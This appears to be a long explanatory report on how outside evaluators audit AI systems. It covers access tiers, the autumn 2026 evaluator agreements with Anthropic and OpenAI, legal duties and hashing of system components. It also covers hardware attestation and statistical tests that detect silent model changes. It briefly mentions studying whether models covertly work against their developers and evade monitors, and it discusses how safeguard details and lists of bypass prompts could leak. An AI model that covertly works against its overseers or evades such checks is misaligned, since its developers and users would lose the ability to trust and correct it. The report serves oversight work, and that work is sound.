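| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly black-box testing of one system | Company statements, largely at face value | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | That the areas they sampled are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
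| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, with unannounced inspections | Very little from the company; wholly new forms of evasion could still succeed | Several million dollars a year |

The role of a system description changes most between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, the description is another company statement. At AAL-2, auditors use it to plan their work, but they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves and confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately, AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year, AAL-3 very difficult, and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

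They also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without an adequate reason, as financial auditors may when a client withholds evidence. Under this rule, an unexplained blank beside "account monitor" in a description would count against any claim that depends on the monitor, and the evaluator shouldn't assume that the monitor works.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

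In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", which would let them look up a system's configuration themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed the idea in an essay, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive such access. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions, to narrow the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and the evaluators' understanding.

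Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* that Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

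These exclusions still allow a thorough system description. For example, an evaluator can identify a set of weights by its hash without knowing the architecture. The ban on customer data is more limiting, because METR can't read real conversations to check whether the safeguards work in practice as documented.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators, and METR's are the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access afterwards. Anthropic is also at an early stage of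 work with Accenture and has held early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task: checkpoints, technical documentation, source code, monitoring systems, training and test data, and conversations with the engineers responsible. That covers most of what an evaluator would need to check a system description, but each agreement gives access to only part of it.

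The newsletter thezvi reproduces much of the detail of Apollo's and METR's arrangements with OpenAI. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. For the first stage, Apollo will see selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions during training, and behaviours that the monitors flagged. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run and set its own priorities within it. The scope of a broader METR assessment of OpenAI's monitors has not yet been agreed.

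Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test for behaviours such as deception and manipulation. The two organisations plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, with access to more models and to information on how results affect release decisions. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Its role is therefore closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls lending expertise than to an independent check.

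Apollo's publication terms are the most fully documented of the four. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

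Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a classifier was off for a week in October, although the documents list it as on. Apollo would have to find the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. This requirement protects OpenAI from having rumors published as fact. It also lets the company respond first to a correction of its own records, and an engineer might not mention the problem for fear that the company would hear of it.

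Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff the teams may speak to. The article discloses that the magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

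Mikita Balesni, who worked at OpenAI until recently, recalls outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. In October, METR proposed access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR is narrower than that proposal.

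OpenAI told NPR, in a statement carried by Boise State Public Radio, that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can request formal statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the access is deep and covers some of OpenAI researchers' most sensitive tools.

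Anthropic had announced much broader terms for METR a month earlier, so the absence of standards doesn't explain the difference from the pledge. The critics are right that OpenAI has not provided employee-like access. Their argument against the pilots themselves is weaker, because the pilots give evaluators checkpoints and internal records that most have never had. Nathan Calvin, one of the critics quoted in thezvi, calls the pilots reasonable collaborations if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

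Anthropic's arrangement also has weaknesses, since only METR has the full terms and Anthropic chose METR. Reuters had reported earlier in October that both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. By late November, METR was the only evaluator reported to have employee-like access at either company, and the reports from OpenAI's four pilots had not yet appeared.

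### What the law adds

Most legal duties to describe an AI system are owed to regulators. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and to give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities. Providers must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build the model into their own products. Some open-source models are exempt. The article does not give outside evaluators a right to either set unless they are regulators or such companies.

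Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

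Osmere's own rule is stricter because any change to a classifier threshold requires a new major version. Under the Code, Osmere would have to update its Model Report promptly only if the change seriously weakened its safety case. A regulator could therefore have a report that complies with the Code but gives evaluators who rely on it the wrong threshold.

The Code also requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" open. Charnock and colleagues interpret it to mean that evaluation teams should receive the system prompt, the specification of intended behaviour, training data and past results where these suit the risk and the method. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. For monitoring after release, outside evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safety measures, along with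 their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 is the minimum that satisfies the Code, but accept that others may disagree.

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. Charnock and colleagues report that AEF-1 recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities. Evaluators can cite the standard when negotiating with a developer, but the developer can decline to adopt it.

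California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, including the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The report is for the public, and the duty to publish it doesn't entitle evaluators to a system description. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pledge is voluntary, so the details depend on contracts like the ones above.

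### Shared blind spots

An error in the developer's description could mislead every evaluator who relies on it. Suppose Osmere writes that its system Pellwright can download files from only one approved library, but a forgotten setting also lets it reach an internal server. Three evaluators rely on this description without testing access to the server, and all report that the network restrictions are sound. Their reports look like three independent confirmations, but they all repeat Osmere's mistake.

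Suppose three evaluators search for the server independently and without the document, and each has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that all three miss it is 2.7% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the document persuades all three not to look, they will all miss it. If only one of them searches anyway, the chance that all three miss it is 30%.

Brundage and colleagues describe a related danger in auditing: examining whatever is easiest to read instead of whatever poses the most risk. A well-written description makes one configuration very easy to read. Osmere might run an internal version of Pellwright with broader permissions and never describe it, and evaluators who start from the existing document could fail to ask about it.

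Evaluators can check the document against evidence the developer didn't prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues suggest drawing random samples from logs and comparing public documents with private ones. In the example, the network logs would show connections to the internal server. Many evaluators lack the access these checks need, and even those who have it may struggle with the amount of material. When METR staff and another researcher investigated OpenAI's agents after the July attack on Hugging Face, they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said those agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. People with that much to read need a guide, and usually only the developer can supply one.

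Interviews also help, because staff know things that nobody thought to write down. Von Arx argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Interviews will be less useful if the company selects the people, or if those people share the document's mistake. For example, the engineer who configured Pellwright's network access may sincerely believe that there is only one route out. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would at least remove the pressure of a manager's presence.

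Another safeguard is to have some evaluators work without the document. The Frontier Model Forum values outsiders partly because they challenge assumptions that internal teams overlook, and they are more likely to do so before they have read those assumptions. Evaluators without the document will waste some effort and misread some refusals. Charnock and colleagues say that information about internal tests and safeguards can also help outsiders find what the developer missed.

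A sensible compromise would be to withhold most of the document from one team for the first week or two of its work. The team would still need the snapshot identifier, to tie its results to a known configuration, and any restrictions required for safe testing. It would then read the full description and compare it with its findings. Each discrepancy would point to an error in either the document or the team's understanding. This is practical in a four-month engagement but hardly in a one-week test.

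A shared document does have the drawback raised in the objection. If Osmere answered each evaluator's questions separately, its answers might be inconsistent, which could expose the mistake. But the evaluators would have to compare answers, which confidentiality terms like OpenAI's make difficult without permission. With a single versioned document, an evaluator who finds the error can report it to Osmere, which can correct it for everyone. On balance, the shared document is better as long as evaluators treat it as a set of claims to test and at least one of them looks beyond it.

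### Safeguard details in the wrong hands

Attackers could still get safeguard details that are kept out of the public copy, because evaluators' copies could leak. The Frontier Model Forum warns that documents about safety measures have to balance completeness against the risk of exploitation. Charnock and colleagues share the concern, particularly about known weaknesses and the sets of adversarial prompts that developers use in training. They add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

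OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes details of how their safeguards work, documented vulnerabilities, and classifier scores, so that the institutes could find weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think ordinary precautions can reduce the risk further. They suggest measures such as accounts that expire automatically, records of who opened which file, and reading rooms on the developer's premises. The AI Security Institute gives staff access only to what their role requires and uses code names for companies and testing exercises.

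Secure hardware may eventually help. Brundage and colleagues describe trials in which Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used it to protect both the model and the evaluator's tests. So far, the trials have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

Some details are much riskier to share than others. An attacker can do little with a threshold of 0.80 without a way to see how the classifier scores a request. But an attacker who obtained a list of prompts that have already got past the classifier could use them with little extra work. Osmere could include the threshold in every evaluator's copy of the description and let people read the list only in its own offices. The description would still record that the list exists and when Osmere last changed it.

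Some evaluators are better off without the secret details. A team estimating how long an ordinary criminal would need to get past Pellwright's classifiers should start with only what that criminal could know, while a team looking for as many weaknesses as possible in two weeks should start with Osmere's list. Each report needs to state what information the team had, because breaking in after six hours with the list is a different result from doing so without it.

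## Linking the description to the system actually served

A system description that is accurate when the developer issues it may be wrong about the product two months later. Applying a published result to that product therefore requires a checkable link from the evaluation to the system customers are using now. Abraham and Bucknall call this link a chain of custody, a term from criminal courts for the record of who held a piece of evidence between its discovery and the trial.

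Suppose an evaluator publishes a report on Pellwright in October, and a bank considering the product reads it in November. The report must name the fixed snapshot, pellwright-2026-08-24, rather than the product or its alias. The bank must be able to call that snapshot and have some way to tell that the answers come from it. The system prompt, the classifiers and Osmere's usage policy must also be the same as during the test.

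The usage policy matters because evaluators may judge refusals against it. If Osmere begins in October to allow authorised customers to run security tests, a refusal that was correct in September becomes a fault. Pellwright's description has no row for the policy. Osmere could add one, with a dated copy of the policy, under a new patch number.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that belonged to a different version from the one it released. The score came from LMArena, a website that calculates ratings from visitors' votes on which of two unnamed models gave the better answer. In its 5 April announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta offered Llama 4 Maverick for download but cited a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show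 promise on standard tests* (2025).

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, LMArena identified the tested model as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta had customised it to appeal to human voters, and LMArena said the company should have made that clearer. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the comparisons and promised to add the version that developers could download, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder cautions that score differences on the leaderboard are often marginal, so a fall of 30 places may exaggerate the difference in quality.

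Meta partly disclosed the substitution by including the word "experimental" in its announcement. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that Meta labelled the entry correctly and that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta didn't warn that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away. The leaderboard named an exact version, which was of little use to developers who had downloaded a different one.

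Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said users were reporting uneven quality because hosts were still setting up the models. That may explain some complaints, but LMArena had tested a different model. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

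LMArena promised to update its policies, but its September 2025 policy still didn't require the tested and released models to match (LMArena, 2025). Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), issued in April under the site's new name, requires developers who want a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they intend to release. Arena removes the entry if it finds a difference. It also marks scores from pre-release testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. These votes offer better protection than the written confirmation because they don't depend on the developer's word.

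The confirmation also covers only the model. The April policy lets a provider choose the system prompt used on the site for a publicly released model, so visitors might vote on answers shaped by a prompt that other users don't have. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, omits the sentence allowing this.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall reported how often outsiders can connect an evaluation to a served system. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The 29 questions covered topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven hosting services, with four extra questions about hosting.

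One rater scored every company using public documents and ordinary API access, recording the source, date and relevant passage for each score. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not rescore the companies. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. Cohere scored 22 out of a possible 35, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's. Its maximum was lower because it has no comparable chatbot. The answers to individual questions are more useful here than the totals, which cover much besides traceability, including how many days' notice a company gives before it retires a model.

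| What outsiders can find or do | Providers |
|---|---|
| See versioned or dated model identifiers | 9 of 9 |
| Read numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Find an identifier documented as fixed | 5 of 9 |
| Look up which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Learn which callable snapshot a safety evaluation tested | 1 of 9, partially |
| Trace an API response to the evaluation of that snapshot | 0 of 9 |
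| Find a usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |

Seven of the companies publish numerical results from safety testing, and six compare safety across successive versions, so the missing links don't mean that the companies neglect this testing. But most of them attach the results to the name of a model family.

Anthropic is the partial exception, because its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. The highest figure is reasonable for a worst-case estimate, but readers can't attribute it to the released snapshot.

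No provider gave outsiders a way to confirm that a response came from the system it had evaluated. An API response may include a dated model name, but the provider supplies that name. Even if Osmere's server labelled every answer pellwright-2026-08-24, the bank would still rely on Osmere's word for which weights, prompt and classifiers were used.

A detailed evaluation can still leave unclear which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's forty-page GPT-5 system card reports safety scores for models it calls gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers can call gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't state which dated snapshot produced the scores. A reader might guess from the date that it was this one, but couldn't rule out that OpenAI had tested an earlier checkpoint.

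Results reported under different names can also describe the same model. In one update, DeepSeek moved both its deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder aliases to its V2.5 model, keeping the two names so that customers' existing software would still work. DeepSeek publicly recorded changes to the model behind each alias, so an evaluator who noted the date of a test can usually work out the version.

The date of a test doesn't always identify which snapshot was tested. Anthropic's *Models overview* stated in 2025 that the company moved its aliases to a new snapshot "typically within a week" of release. A test through an alias during that week could have reached either the old snapshot or the new one. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by calling the dated snapshot directly and saving the model name returned with each response.

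Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. Seven of the nine companies run both, and none discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. A regulator who sees a worrying answer in the chatbot therefore can't tell whether a hospital using the API has the same model.

Abraham and Bucknall could see only public information. A zero means that outsiders can't check something, but the company may still keep careful records internally or show them to evaluators under contract. They also haven't measured how closely a second rater would agree with the first. They write that four of nine providers publish changelogs describing changes in a model's behaviour, but the score beside that statement is 3 of 9. In one passage they also list claude-sonnet-4-6 as an alias, although Anthropic documents that name as a fixed snapshot. Neither error affects the finding that no provider lets outsiders trace a response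 to its evaluation.

### The same name at different hosts

A snapshot can disappear from one service and remain available on another. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere retired one version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock's retirement date for the same version was about eleven months later.

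These gaps may let evaluators repeat an old test at the second host after the developer has withdrawn the model. But they would be testing a different system if the second host used other filters or stored the weights at another precision. For example, Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same weights.

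Groq automatically sends requests for some older Llama model names to newer variants. This keeps customers' software working, but an evaluator repeating a test under the old name would get answers from a different model instead of an error message.

Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier flags a user's request to Claude Fable 5, the request goes to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Developers using the API can choose a similar arrangement. With the default setting, Anthropic selects the replacement model according to the type of refusal, but for some types the refusal stands because there is no replacement.

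Suppose an evaluator sends 500 biology questions to Fable 5 and another model answers 60 of them. A single score for "Fable 5" would combine two models' work. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* states that the API marks responses it has retried on another model, and Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, records which model produced each answer. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* adds that the fallback option works only through Anthropic's own API. On Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Azure, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning, so the same test script could record an answer through Anthropic's API and a refusal on another platform.

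These labels may not always have been complete. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that for Fable 5's first two days, until 11 June 2026, one category of requests went to Opus 4.8 without notice to the user or API caller. It says Anthropic had disclosed the practice only in the system card and reversed it after criticism. If the report is accurate, an evaluator who relied on the labels during those two days could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

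### Terms that restrict benchmarking

Outside researchers could investigate some of these differences by running their own tests, but the provider's terms of service may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could extend to it. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to build or support competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly cover benchmarking.

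The count therefore combines one clear prohibition with five clauses that are open to interpretation. A university measuring refusals isn't obviously competing with OpenAI, and a provider might never object. The uncertainty could still deter a small research group that lacks the money for a legal dispute and can't risk losing its account. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products, and that press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Because the two companies compete directly, the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

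Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 are the only three providers without such restrictions, and none of them scored above 15 points on the scorecard. Cohere has the highest percentage score and the plainest ban. The pattern also appears among hosts. Together AI, the only host to disclose numerical precision for each model, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

Evaluators who negotiate a contract can settle the question there. For everyone else, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect good-faith benchmarking for research, auditing or governance. Researchers might have to publish their methods, work non-commercially and notify the provider within a set period. The proposal comes with a set of triggers for deciding which changes providers must disclose.

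### What names and hashes prove

The easiest remedy is for every evaluation report to name the dated snapshot tested, and for the provider to keep that snapshot available. The name doesn't prove which files are on the server, but it commits the provider to a specific claim. If Osmere promises that pellwright-2026-08-24 will never change and an evaluator later finds that it has, Osmere can't reply that the name always referred to the latest version. Evaluators can detect some such changes by running statistical tests on the model's answers.

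A content hash ties the name to the files, because anyone with the same files can compute the same hash. This is a strong check when the weights are open. If LMArena had published a hash of the Maverick files it tested, developers could have hashed their own downloads and seen that the hashes didn't match.

A hash mismatch doesn't show how much two models differ. Converting the weights to a lower precision produces a new hash even if the answers hardly change. Osmere serves Pellwright at 8-bit precision, so it should publish the hash of the 8-bit files that its servers load rather than the hash of the original checkpoint.

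Replicate, a hosting company, already uses hashes in its version names, and its sample code calls an image generator by a 64-character string. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest link they found at any provider or host, because old versions remain available and an evaluator can record the hash and call the same version later. They conclude that the evaluator can verify that the two versions are bit-identical. The evaluator can check that the names match, but without being able to download the files, still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

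Some models on the service work differently. Replicate's *Official models* (2025) introduced a category of models that customers can call without specifying a version, and Replicate says it keeps them updated to the latest version. An evaluator who uses one may get both the convenience and the drawbacks of an alias.

Outsiders can't hash a closed model's weights because they don't have the files. The weights hash in Pellwright's description becomes useful only if Osmere lets someone calculate it on the company's own machines. Until then, the hash is a commitment to a specific set of weights, which an auditor could check a year later if Osmere has kept the files.

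### Why the weights hash misses a new classifier

On 13 September, an evaluator sends Pellwright 200 malicious requests, and the input classifier blocks 150 of them. The next day, Osmere replaces version 5 of the classifier with version 6. The evaluator repeats the test on 15 September, and the classifier blocks 182.

The weights hash is 9f2c…e41b on both days because the classifier has its own files, so replacing it doesn't change Pellwright's weights. An evaluator who checked only that hash would conclude that the system was the same and have no explanation for the 32 extra blocks.

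A commercial model's behavior can also change under a fixed name. Anthropic tells customers who notice unexpected changes that the most likely cause is an update to the surrounding infrastructure, which includes the classifiers. It also says it has been adjusting Fable 5's safeguards since launch. A result about those safeguards needs its own date and version, even if the weights haven't changed.

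Osmere could solve this by hashing every component and then hashing the completed list.

| Component | 13 September | 15 September |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9f2c…e41b | 9f2c…e41b |
| System prompt | 4ad7…90c2 | 4ad7…90c2 |
| Harness | b35e…2f18 | b35e…2f18 |
| Input classifier | 77e0…1b5d | d216…c8a3 |
| Output classifier | 08fa…6e47 | 08fa…6e47 |
| Classifier thresholds | e9c1…53d0 | e9c1…53d0 |
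| Whole list | 51d0…7a9e | c83b…06f4 |

The last row changes whenever anything above it changes, so evaluators need to watch only one value. Osmere's server could return it with every answer. An evaluator whose test was under way when the change happened would see that the first 312 answers had one value and the rest had another, and could report the two groups separately.

Osmere also has to sign the list with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the list came from Osmere and that nobody has altered it since. The signature alone doesn't stop Osmere from backdating a new list, so Osmere could also deposit each list with an outside body on the day it takes effect.

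A published hash can reveal short values. If two thresholds each lie between 0.00 and 1.00 and have two decimal places, there are only 10,201 possible pairs. An attacker could hash them all in moments and see which one matches the published hash. Osmere can prevent this by adding a long random string to the thresholds before hashing them, and giving that string only to evaluators who are allowed to know the values.

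A signed list could also help readers tell when a finding has expired. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. A report on Pellwright could print 51d0…7a9e as one of its conditions, and the bank would compare that value with the one in its own responses before relying on the report.

The list proves that Osmere made a particular claim about its system at a particular time, but not that the claim is true. Osmere might install the new classifier on half its servers and forget to update the list, and the list's signature would still be valid. Such mistakes are less likely if each server builds the list from the files it has loaded, but evaluators still have to trust the server.

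### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation reduces the need for that trust. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts in the processor and that the machine's owner can't normally extract. When the machine starts, the processor records a hash of the software being loaded. That software then hashes the weights and other files before using them, and adds those hashes to the record.

To check the machine, the evaluator sends it a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed statement that contains the hashes and the number. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate, then compares the hashes with Osmere's list. Because the statement contains the fresh number, it can't be one that Osmere saved before changing the classifier.

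The evaluator also has to know that the answers come from the machine that produced the signed statement. Otherwise Osmere could use one machine to produce correct statements and another to answer questions. One solution is to put the key for the evaluator's encrypted connection in the statement, so that only the machine that passed the check can read the requests.

If all this works, the evaluator has good evidence that a genuine processor loaded particular files and is handling the connection. The evidence depends on the manufacturer's honesty and the processor's resistance to tampering. It also depends on someone having inspected the hashed software, because a program that ignores its own classifier would still produce a valid statement.

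Attestation also has to cover all the hardware the system uses. A large model runs across many processors, and its classifiers and router may be on other machines. Osmere could also reserve properly configured machines for evaluators and serve its customers from others. Attestation would rule this out only if customers, or auditors acting for them, could run the same check on ordinary connections.

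The secure-hardware trials by Anthropic and the AI Security Institute involved only small systems, so attestation of a whole commercial service will still take some time.

In the meantime, evaluators who work inside a company could do a simpler version by hand. They could pick 20 serving machines at random on an unannounced day, watch an engineer hash the files on each, and compare the results with the signed list. If a tenth of the machines had the wrong classifier, a sample of 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time. The results would apply only to that day, and the check would miss any machine Osmere had left off the inventory.

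## Detecting changes that nobody announced

Most evaluators can't hash the files on Osmere's machines, but they can send Pellwright the same prompts on two dates and compare the answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, something in the system has probably changed, even if the snapshot name and the signed list of hashes have not.

The comparison is a two-sample hypothesis test. P is how often the reference system gives each possible answer to each prompt, and Q is the same for the system now behind the API. The null hypothesis is that P and Q are equal. The evaluator collects answers from both systems and calculates a number that is larger the more the two sets differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a number at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. An evaluator who reports a change whenever the p-value is below 0.05 will get a false alarm in 5%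 of tests on an unchanged system. The test's power is its chance of detecting a change that did happen.

An evaluator can run a trusted copy of an open-weight model as the reference, but for a closed model like Pellwright, the reference usually has to be the API's own earlier answers. The evaluator needs to collect those answers during the original test because it can't collect them two months later.

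### Why exact matching fails

Evaluators can't treat every difference between two answers to the same question as a change in the system, because models choose their words partly at random. Answers vary even at temperature 0, when a model should take the most probable token every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why.

The main cause is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, the order can affect the total. For example, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, also called *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, notes that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ leaves 0, but doing the subtraction first leaves 0.1. Such errors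 rarely matter, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. According to the same post, Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, but all 1,000 were identical when it used code that gives the same result at any batch size.

Some serving software now offers deterministic inference. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two training runs with identical results. If commercial providers adopted such code, evaluators could compare answers word for word at temperature 0. But Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines as finding that the outputs of nearly all services still vary with load, so evaluators need to compare answers statistically.

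### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the approach that later methods build on. Their test collects several answers to each prompt from both the reference and the API. It compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is the average count for pairs of reference answers, plus the average for pairs of API answers, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.

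Suppose two reference answers agree on average at 12 of 50 positions, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer agree at 9. The statistic is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether 6 is unusual, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

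Gao and colleagues tried the test on open-weight models they had altered themselves, using 25 unfinished Wikipedia passages and an average of ten answers to each. Its median power was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hiding a statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. This helps evaluators because they may not know what a developer has trained its model on.

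In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider. All were meant to serve one of four Llama models, but 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. Each check cost less than a dollar.

A check that finds no difference is harder to interpret. With 77.4% power, the test misses nearly a quarter of changes of that kind. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers and warned that passing it doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the right model, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

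*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be hard for providers to detect. If a test repeatedly sends the same odd prompts, a provider could recognise them and answer with the genuine model. This method sends 100 ordinary user prompts once each, so the traffic looks like a customer's. The evaluator also runs a trusted copy of the model to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

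The trusted copy then scores every answer by how surprising its words are. At each position, it lists all possible tokens from most to least probable and takes the logarithm of the answer token's place on that list. The score is the average of these logarithms. If the API's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.37. When both models are the same, ranks are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the API's model has changed, they tend to bunch together. The Cramér–von Mises test measures this by sorting the ranks, comparing each with its expected value under even spacing, and adding up the squared differences.

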